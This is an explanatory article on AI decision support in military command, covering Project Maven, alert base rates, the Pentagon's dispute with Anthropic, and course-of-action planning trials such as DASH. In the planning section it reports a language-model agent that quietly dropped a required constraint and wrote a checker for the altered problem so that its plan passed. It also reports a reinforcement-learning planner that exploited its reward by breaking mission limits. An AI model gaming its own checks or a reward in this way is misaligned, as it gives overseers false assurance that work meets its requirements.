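# Human-AI teaming in military command and decision support

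## What commanders decide and what decision support means

Human-AI teaming in military command is the practice of dividing the work behind a military decision between people and AI software, while a person stays responsible for the decision. The people are commanders, their staffs and intelligence analysts. The software sorts surveillance footage and reports, estimates what may happen next, and proposes targets or plans. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, lists four parts of a team: the humans, the machines, their interactions, and the interfaces they use to interact. The study includes software with no physical form among the machines, because many people take "human-machine teaming" to mean only a pilot with a flight of drones.

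In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander leading the war, credited AI tools with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Judging either statement requires some idea of what a commander's decision consists of.

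### The commander, the staff and the analysts

The US Army defines command and control as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission (U.S. Army, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*). In practice, the commander chooses what to attack or defend, with which forces, when, and at what risk.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the steps in a strike on a single target. Beforehand, the commander has to find the target, confirm its identity, learn what surrounds it, and estimate the harm to civilians and the enemy's likely response. The plan must also fit the available weapons, the wider strategy and the laws of war, which require all feasible precautions against harming civilians. During the attack, the commander may have to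 call off the strike if the target moves or civilians enter the area. Afterwards, analysts work out whether the strike succeeded, and the commander may order another attack or an investigation. The process can take months for a planned operation, but a crew defending against an incoming missile has only seconds to act.

Commanders of larger units do little of this alone. In the US Army, a staff follows the military decision-making process, described in The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial reference guide based on Army doctrine. The staff analyses the mission and develops several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying it out. It then analyses and compares them, the commander picks one, and the staff turns it into an order. Each staff member looks for information in their own field, works out how it affects the courses of action, and makes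 recommendations. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which publishes a handbook on the process, warns that errors in the early steps cause more and more trouble as planning goes on.

The commander's choice therefore rests on many smaller choices by other people, such as which report to pass up and which option to drop. A 2018 article from NDU Press, the publishing house of the US National Defense University, complained that staffs now brief the commander at almost every step and that the commander's own part in the reasoning has shrunk badly. That complaint was not about AI, but it bears on Cooper's promise because the final decision was already a small part of the decision-making.

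Intelligence analysts supply much of what the staff works with. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996), a doctrine manual, sorts information into four levels:

- raw data, such as a radar signal or undeveloped film;
- processed data, such as enemy positions on a map;
- knowledge, which is data that someone has checked for reliability and relevance and combined with other data;
- understanding, a judgement of what the whole situation means.

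The manual opens with a story about the gap between the lower levels and the top one. A new intelligence officer starts his first briefing with the expected rainfall, and the colonel interrupts him. The colonel wants to know whether the helicopters can fly, whether the tanks will bog down in mud, and what the enemy is doing. Computers have long turned signals into maps. Militaries now want software that also helps answer questions like the colonel's.

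### The decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist, developed the best-known model of this work, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. "Decision cycle" is the general name for such a sequence. Boyd was using the expression "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but sketched the loop only in the 1990s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on the strategy blog Slightly East of New.

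Observing means taking in information about one's own forces, the surroundings and the enemy. Orienting means interpreting that information using estimates and assumptions. The commander then decides, and acts by issuing orders, supervising how they are carried out and watching the results. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. Every commander in a force runs a cycle like this, but not all at the same pace.

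The model is about competition. If one side completes a cycle in an hour and its opponent needs three, the faster side will have changed the situation more than once by the time the slower side acts, and the slower side's orders will fit circumstances that have passed. The U.S. Marine Corps concludes that speed matters only relative to the enemy's, that a small lead can become decisive if a force exploits it repeatedly, and that a force can gain an advantage by disrupting the enemy's cycle as well as by shortening its own. It adds that a commander must sometimes be willing to wait.

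Waiting for more information usually reduces a commander's uncertainty, but while analysts collect new reports, the old ones go stale and the enemy keeps moving. Marine doctrine treats this tension between uncertainty and time as the fundamental challenge of command and control. AI does not remove the tension, but if software sorts in minutes what took analysts hours, the commander gets more information in the same time. The commander can use the time saved to decide sooner or to learn more before deciding, though each minute can go to only one of these.

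### What decision support systems do

A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends options to a person who can accept or reject them. A navigation app, for example, proposes a route that the driver can take or ignore. Militaries have used such systems for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always gives the same output. Newer ones use machine learning to derive their own rules from examples. This helps with problems too messy for programmers to write rules for, but users often cannot tell why the system produced a particular answer.

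Computer vision is software that finds and classifies objects in images and video. It learns from examples people have labelled, so it marks a shape as a missile when the shape closely matches the training examples labelled "missile".

A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and then answers questions, summarises documents or drafts plans by predicting a likely sequence of words. Its answers are often right, but it can also produce a false answer that sounds fully confident and comes with a made-up justification. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses this danger for commanders.

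Whatever the technique, AI can describe the situation, predict events or recommend action. In an ICRC example, a descriptive system classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more ambitious system infers, with 85% confidence, that the same vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and advises striking it with long-range artillery. Holland Michel also cites an account of a South Korean army command system that displayed only the known facts of the battlefield. Officers still relied on experience to judge whether the enemy might attempt a provocation (a prediction) and which method of attack would work best (a recommendation). Developers now want software to help with those judgements too.

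Description, prediction and recommendation should be treated separately because they fail in different ways. People can often check a description against another sensor or a patrol on the ground. The reliability of a prediction depends on its subject. CSET separates forecasts that rest on physical laws, such as the path of a shell, from forecasts of human behaviour, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. An enemy's next move stays uncertain however good the software is. A recommendation can inherit mistakes from the description and prediction it relies on, and it also involves a preference among outcomes, such as how much risk to one's own troops is worth accepting to spare civilians.

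Holland Michel insists that decision support systems do not make decisions, so even an officer who does exactly what the software proposes has decided. This is right as a claim about responsibility, and the law depends on it, but it is much less informative about the software's influence. When one system merges several analyses that people used to do separately, the officer may be left only to approve or reject the result, a risk Holland Michel himself describes. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) object to the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, when in many reported cases its use seems to weaken the human role.

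### Where a weapon begins

A decision support system may suggest a target, but a person selects it. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the online law and security forum Just Security, distinguishes the two kinds of weapon by whether an operator chooses the target.

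The same recognition program can send its output to an analyst's screen or to a weapon's guidance system, so the software alone does not determine whether a system is decision support. Altius drones from the defence company Anduril can recognise and track targets on their own, but operators reportedly make the final call on each attack. With such drones, keeping a human in the decision depends as much on operating procedure as on engineering.

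The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons matters a great deal for regulation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive therefore does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, even though such software shapes lethal decisions. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

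### Decision advantage

Decision advantage is the benefit of making better or faster decisions than the opponent. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that differences in the capability and speed of decision-making will be decisive as AI spreads through command.

"Better or faster" covers speed, accuracy and the range of options, which are easier to assess separately. Speed is the time a side needs to complete its decision cycle. Accuracy is how well the commander's understanding and resulting choice fit the actual situation. The range of options is the number of workable courses of action the commander can consider before choosing.

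Improving speed, accuracy or the number of options can worsen the others. A faster decision leaves less time for checking, and US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties, which the ICRC cites, recommends "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo. Extra options take time to examine. If software drafts ten plans in a minute, someone still has to read them, and some may be bad. Waiting for greater accuracy can reduce the options, because the enemy may move out of reach.

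The Marine Corps manual has a scene in which all of this goes wrong at once. A battalion commander watches his platoons as symbols on a detailed digital map and orders one of them up a small valley that looks like a perfect approach. The lieutenant on the spot is facing a thicket of thorns that the map does not show, and one of her squads has already seen a better route some 200 yards ahead. The commander decided quickly and knew where his units were. He was wrong about the ground, and his order took the better route away from the person who could see it. (The story dates from 1996, and the screen in it is a decision support system in all but name.)

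How much a decision benefits from accurate software also depends on the habits of the people using it. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that is usually efficient but produces predictable errors. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it should have been followed. Experiments on trust have looked for these errors among soldiers and civilians. The errors matter for any platform on the scale of the Maven Smart System, the main US military software for combining intelligence, managing targets and planning strikes.

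Human-AI teams in command raise three questions. Does the team decide better than the same people would without the AI? Do its decisions yield an advantage over an opponent who is adapting and trying to deceive it? Does that advantage depend on the opponent lacking similar systems? A favorable answer to one does not imply a favorable answer to the next. A staff may choose its targets more accurately and still lose the campaign. If both sides halve the length of their decision cycles, neither becomes faster relative to the other.

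## How AI gathers and sorts battlefield information

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched. The backlog has since grown. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent only about 3% of their time on analysis and the rest on getting the data together.

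The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to use AI for this kind of work. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the platform where people see and use the results. Other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, have supplied the image-recognition models that feed it. A wrong target can therefore come from a model, a database or a user, and the platform will display it the same way regardless of the source.

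### One report's path through Maven

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher on a desert road. The example is invented, but the steps below follow CSIS's account of the Pentagon's public demonstrations and of Palantir's documents.

The video is one of many feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to its version of Maven in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite radar, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many of these systems use their own data formats, so analysts used to consult separate terminals and sometimes carried printouts between them. Maven puts all the data on one map. Combining reports from many sensors and databases into one picture is called data fusion. In this case, it might place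 an intercepted radio call next to the video of the truck.

A computer-vision model then scans the video and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. This is difficult because an object may cover as few as three pixels. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, described an early failure. Microsoft found subclasses of objects too hard to identify and fell back on two labels, people and vehicles. Experienced drone screeners, by contrast, could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. The project had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, which a single label for people cannot do.

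Manson says the models improved, especially after 2022, when the United States began looking for Russian equipment on Ukraine's behalf. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the tip. This is a single success, reported without the number of tips that led nowhere. When an interviewer asked how accurately Maven identifies military targets, Manson gave no rate.

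Next, an analyst looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label. CSIS describes this validation as quick and straightforward, which is probably true when the analyst only has to decide whether the object is a launcher. The analyst may need other feeds or other people to find out whether the launcher is a decoy, whether it still works, or who is inside the building beside it.

The launcher now appears as a dot on the shared map. Manson compares the display to Google Earth, with white dots that give each object's coordinates, elevation, description and whether it is friend or foe. Headquarters in different places see the same live map, though each user's role and clearance limit what they can see. Because the map is shared, a mistaken "foe" label also reaches every headquarters at once.

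A user who selects the dot gets a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. CSIS names time to strike, distance and fuel as the criteria for comparing them, none of which concerns civilians. The interface shows where civilian populations are, but the ranking may not account for them, so a person has to weigh that information against the ranking.

The request then moves through the same software, up the chain of command and on to the firing unit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The figure given in September was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

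After the strike, users watch the result through the same feeds, and analysts can store their damage assessments in the system. The Pentagon could in principle use those records to calculate how often a yellow box was right, but CSIS reports no such figure.

### What large language models add

A computer-vision model does only the job its developers trained it for, while a large language model can work with almost anything in text form, including the output of other models. Palantir connects large language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform.

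Most visibly, analysts can now ask questions in ordinary language. Someone tracking the launcher might ask which similar vehicles have come within range of a certain port since Monday, without building a database query. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives information and several courses of action, and starts carrying out parts of a plan from the same window. The demonstration showed functions that Palantir still planned to build. By March 2026, the company was describing agents that take in detections from drone sensors and suggest next steps.

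Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and maps, told Manson that language models can also absorb thousands of detections and find patterns over time. One such pattern might be a truck returning to the same shed every third night. Batir added that the models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. That is a much bolder use because it involves forecasting human behaviour, and CSET warned that accurate models for this are lacking.

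Other tools deal with documents. One answers questions about files that users upload, another lets people who cannot program build small functions, and a third helps staff work out which intelligence the rules allow them to share with allies. The third may be the easiest to justify, because sharing intelligence with allies is notoriously slow and an officer can check the rule it cites before releasing anything.

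An analyst can check a yellow box marking a detected object by looking at the image beneath it. A language model's summary is harder to check because it may draw on thousands of detections. If a summary based on 3,000 detections states that launchers have been gathering in the north, the analyst has to reopen a sample of the records, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. Any false detections among the 3,000 also become part of a statement that reads as a finding.

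### The claimed gains in speed

The best-known evidence for Maven's value comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now takes place three times a year, according to the Pentagon. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets.

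With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the US cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Probasco (2024) in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

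The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 is striking but hard to interpret. Probasco does not say which measure of performance the two cells had in common, and she considers details of the system's use unfit to publish because US forces still rely on it. An exercise against practice targets is also easier than a war against people who hide. The two headcounts may cover different things, since 20 is the size of the corps' targeting cell and 2,000 is the staff from which the Iraq cell "benefitted". At least 21 companies helped to develop Maven for the exercises, and the 20 does not include their engineers. A large saving in labour still seems very likely, but the exact ratio of 100 to 1 is less certain.

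Army leaders want to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds for the unit as a whole. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. Probasco does not report that any unit has reached this goal.

Claims about daily capacity range from roughly 100 targets to 1,000 and then 5,000. CSIS says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the system existed, which puts the earlier capacity at about 100. The 5,000 figure is calculated from speedups that an anonymous NGA official described to Manson, tenfold from computer vision and a further fivefold from language models.

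Maven already had a language model when the war began, so the series cannot treat the 1,000 strikes as the result of computer vision alone, with another fivefold increase still to come. The first day's pace also did not last. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Software that can process 5,000 targets a day does not produce 5,000 strikes, because aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets all limit a campaign.

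Palantir's own figures are larger and less consistent. In March 2026, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now handled twice as many in two weeks. By October, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, he was comparing 50 people working for two weeks with one person working for four hours, this time to plan 1,000 strikes in a day. Sankar may have been describing different tasks, and his company sells the system.

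A thousand strikes in four hours works out to about 14 seconds each. At that speed, a planner could plausibly assign weapons to targets that other people had already checked, but nobody could examine the evidence for a target. If anyone did examine it, they did so elsewhere, in hours that the comparison leaves out.

These figures all measure speed, volume or labour, not accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this with a description of the interface. Testing the claim would require the share of alerts that were correct, the share of real targets the software missed, and the share of errors human reviewers caught. It would also require the same numbers for a staff working without Maven.

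The closest thing to evidence on accuracy is two anecdotes in Probasco's study. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. The anecdotes reflect well on the soldiers, who had worked with the system through repeated 90-day rounds of development and testing. They also show that accuracy in the field varied enough for people to notice without measuring it.

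### Why most alerts can be false

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it classifies nearly every object correctly. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose an area contains 100,000 objects, of which 500 are real targets. A detector finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 475 targets and misses 25, but it also flags 995 of the other 99,500 objects. Analysts therefore receive 1,470 alerts, of which 475, or about 32%, are correct.

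The cause is the rarity of targets. Other objects outnumber them by 199 to 1, so a tiny error rate among the many outweighs a high success rate among the few. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false flags, then the share of alerts that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
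|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| Detector finds every target | 500 | 995 | 33% |
| False flags fall from 1% to 0.1% | 475 | about 100 | 83% |
| Area holds 5,000 targets instead of 500 | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |

Cutting false flags makes alerts much more trustworthy, while even perfect detection barely helps, so a vendor's claim that a model "finds 95% of targets" is little guide to how far to believe an alert. The last row uses the same detector as the first but looks far better because targets are common, as they might be on a practice range or a front line full of armour. The detector would look much worse in a city with a few hidden launchers. For this reason alone, good results in an exercise may not carry over to a war.

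An alert that is right 32% of the time is still useful, because analysts can examine 1,470 objects instead of 100,000, and about one in three will be a real target. Such an alert is far too unreliable to justify a strike on its own, so preventing mistaken strikes depends heavily on the human check.

If the analysts reject 90% of the false alerts and keep 95% of the true ones, the approved list will contain about 451 real targets and 100 false ones, so 18% of it will be wrong. At one minute per alert, the review takes 24.5 hours of work, or about 75 minutes for a team of 20. Pressure to work faster would probably lower the 90% rejection rate, and each percentage point lost would add ten false targets to the list. The 25 real targets that the software missed are among the 98,530 objects it did not flag, so analysts would have no reason to open them.

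Data fusion can reduce false alerts. If a second sensor has the same error rates, its errors are independent of the first sensor's, and the system raises an alert only when both agree, false alerts drop from 995 to about 10. True alerts drop only from 475 to 451, so 98% of alerts are correct. This is a strong argument for connecting 179 feeds, but it depends heavily on independence, and sources can share errors. A good decoy looks like a launcher to both a drone and a satellite, and two databases that copied the same outdated entry will agree even though both are wrong.

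Even a perfect detector would only identify an object, and whether an attack on it is legal depends on how it is used and who is nearby. Questions about the data behind US targeting became urgent after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### How far Maven has spread

In 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five of its combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and Harper reports that he linked the growth to the Iran war. Manson gave a lower figure of just over 25,000 accounts a month into that war, perhaps from an older tally.

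The growth looks likely to continue. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. Limited computing power may slow the growth. Mazol said that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it has asked Congress to fund secure ones.

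NATO has its own version, which reached initial operating capability in 2026. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 member nations have access to it, as does everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, says that the generals and admirals are convinced and that the resistance comes from officers of his own rank, who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". The user counts show how many people can log in, but not how many of the 100,000 Americans and their NATO counterparts base decisions on what they see there.

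### Dependence on one model supplier

Until 2026, all of Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. The Pentagon had no ready substitute. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called relying on one supplier a mistake regardless of any quarrel with Anthropic, because that supplier might fall behind its rivals and leave soldiers with a worse model.

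Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Press reports cited by CSIS say US forces were using Claude through Maven in the Iran war, so the Pentagon was replacing part of a targeting system it needed for combat.

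The replacement took about seven months. On 10 September, just after the 180 days ended, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and Maven had switched "months ago". By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. Sankar says the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. People who build applications on the platform choose among them.

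Sankar also says that the change had no operational impact. Michael told reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both have a stake in the switch, and their statements don't address whether the new models make fewer mistakes or different ones. Analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong presumably had to learn the new models' weaknesses.

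The legal dispute is still open. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, holding that the Pentagon had ample support for considering Claude's continued use a national-security risk.

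Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

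Maven uses several models, which makes it less vulnerable to losing any one of them, but Palantir still builds the platform that connects them. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, and says the Pentagon owns the data. In a dispute with Palantir, the Pentagon would keep its data but would probably have to rebuild much of the software that more than 100,000 people now use to view it.

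## How AI drafts and compares courses of action

Suppose a commander has located missile launchers near a port and wants them destroyed before a convoy passes on Thursday, without losing any aircrew. A staff would traditionally draft two or three courses of action. Software can now produce hundreds, and in one US Air Force experiment the best tool made far fewer planning errors than people did. The value of that result depends on how the software builds a plan and what counted as an error.

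### From the commander's intent to a short list

A planner, whether a person or a program, first has to split the commander's intent into goals and limits. If the commander wants launchers destroyed by Thursday, destroying them is a goal, and some plans may destroy more of them than others. The deadline is a limit, as are the fuel each aircraft must have left on landing and the airspace it must avoid. The planner also needs a forecast of the enemy's actions. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) derive this forecast from an assessment of the battlefield and the enemy's capabilities.

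The software then generates candidate plans and checks them against the limits. A 900-kilometre route fails if the aircraft can cover only 800 without using its fuel reserve, and a plan fails if it needs the same tanker in two places at once. The software scores the plans that pass, often by running a simulation that estimates losses on both sides, and shows the commander the few that score best.

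*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a Swedish program does this. In its example, a battalion must stop an attack across the Rådmansö peninsula, and each platoon can go in any of 14 areas. With ten platoons, there are 14^10 possible placements, or about 289 billion if every platoon counts as different, which is far too many to simulate.

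The program therefore starts with 256 placements spread across the range of possibilities and simulates the battle for each. It creates new placements by moving one platoon in a good placement, usually to a nearby area, or by combining two good placements. After each round it drops the worst, and it stops when the highest-ranked placements no longer change. With ten platoons it examines about 4,500 placements in under eight minutes. It may miss the best of the 289 billion, but a staff working by hand would examine only a few.

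Many of the top placements are nearly identical, so the program sorts them into groups and displays the best member of each. With seven platoons, the smallest force that could stop the attack, it formed 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning placement. Schubert and colleagues decided against showing just the best placement because an officer could then only accept or reject it, and might end up ignoring the system.

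### How search software and language models fail

Search software like the Swedish program calculates accurately and without fatigue. Its mistakes come mainly from what its designers left out. The Rådmansö simulation ignores terrain and weather, and its attackers keep to fixed routes wherever the defenders are. A placement that beats those attackers might lose to a commander who notices the defence and drives round it, and the user couldn't see that risk from the score.

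A program that learns by trial and error can also exploit a badly chosen reward. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries plans in a simulator and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. They set limits on such things as the return of crewed aircraft, fuel reserves and closed airspace. The version that ignored these limits earned the highest reward but broke at least one limit in 44% of its test missions. Another version could choose only plans that had passed a check by a separate risk model, and its estimated rate of violations stayed at or below 5% in every scenario.

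Training of this kind may be too slow for a unit in the field. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a US Army prototype for squads and platoons, which often have only hours to plan. Its software must be trained again for each combination of terrain, enemy and mission. Corbett limits this training to six hours on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, whereas earlier reinforcement-learning projects took many hours, days or weeks.

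A large language model needs no simulator and can start from the commander's own words. It can draft a readable plan in seconds, but it may change the problem without reporting the change. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on planning tasks, includes a production problem in which every order had to receive a minimum quantity. The agent that failed treated each order as optional, then wrote a checker for the altered problem, and its plan passed that check. A similar error in a military plan would turn "hold all three bridges" into "hold whichever bridges are worth holding". The error is not inherent in language models, since another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept the rule and earned the top score.

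Smaller models made a related mistake in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026). Some sent several units to the east gate, as requested, but left the other gates uncovered, which broke a standing rule that the user had not repeated.

Developers increasingly combine the two kinds of software. In *IFPV* (2026), a language model drafts the plan, a rule-based program checks it for violations, and the model repairs any that the program finds. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) reviews systems in which the language model instead translates a request into a formal problem and a conventional planner solves it. Both arrangements should catch many arithmetic errors, but they help little if the language model loses a rule while translating and the checker then relies on the translation,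 as happened in *ORAgentBench*. It is safer to have people write the checker's rules separately.

### The DASH experiments

The best-known public trials of these tools are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each of the first three sprints dealt with one.

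DASH 1, held in April 2025, focused on identifying which actions are possible and permissible in response to something on the battlefield, from attack to rescue. Battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. An official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the human-machine team decided in one-seventh of the time and that the software's errors were comparable to people's. Because the aided run came second, practice may explain some of the gain, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

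DASH 2, held that July, tested AI tools for choosing which weapon should strike a given target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute practice runs in which the software gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The tools were again about as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that figure above 90%.

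Major General Robert Claude, who helps oversee the programme, gave a less favourable account in September. Software had produced ten options in about eight seconds and people had produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. An officer might easily miss this error because the aircraft, the weapon and the target would all look reasonable. Subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

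Claude's complaint and the claim that the software's accuracy was "on a par" with people's could both be true if the people made many mistakes too. The claims about speed are harder to reconcile. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster at delivering a list and 400 times faster per option, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. None of these ratios includes the time an officer needs to find the cloudy-day error.

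### What the 97% measures

Participants in DASH 3, in September 2025, had to produce complete battle plans, including supporting aircraft, refuelling and the suppression of air defences. Six companies and one military team built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's options were 97% "viable and tactically valid" and took less than a minute to produce. People typically needed about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable.

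This compares the best of several tools, at 97%, with typical human performance, at 48%. Picking the best result after the fact overstates how good that tool is, because the winner has usually been lucky as well as good. If seven tools each produced viable options 80% of the time and judges scored 30 options from each, chance alone would lift the top score to about 90%. But if all seven were no better than the people, the top score would be only about 60%, so luck is a poor explanation for a gap as wide as 48% to 97%. It would still be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew and to publish the other six tools' scores.

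The people also faced difficult conditions, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the participants under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but some people forgot or misremembered them under stress, whereas Ohlund said the computer "does not forget".

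That is a real advantage, and a war would also involve unfamiliar problems and tired people. But the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The recorded minute doesn't include this work, which somebody would have to redo in a war whenever the guidance or the data changed.

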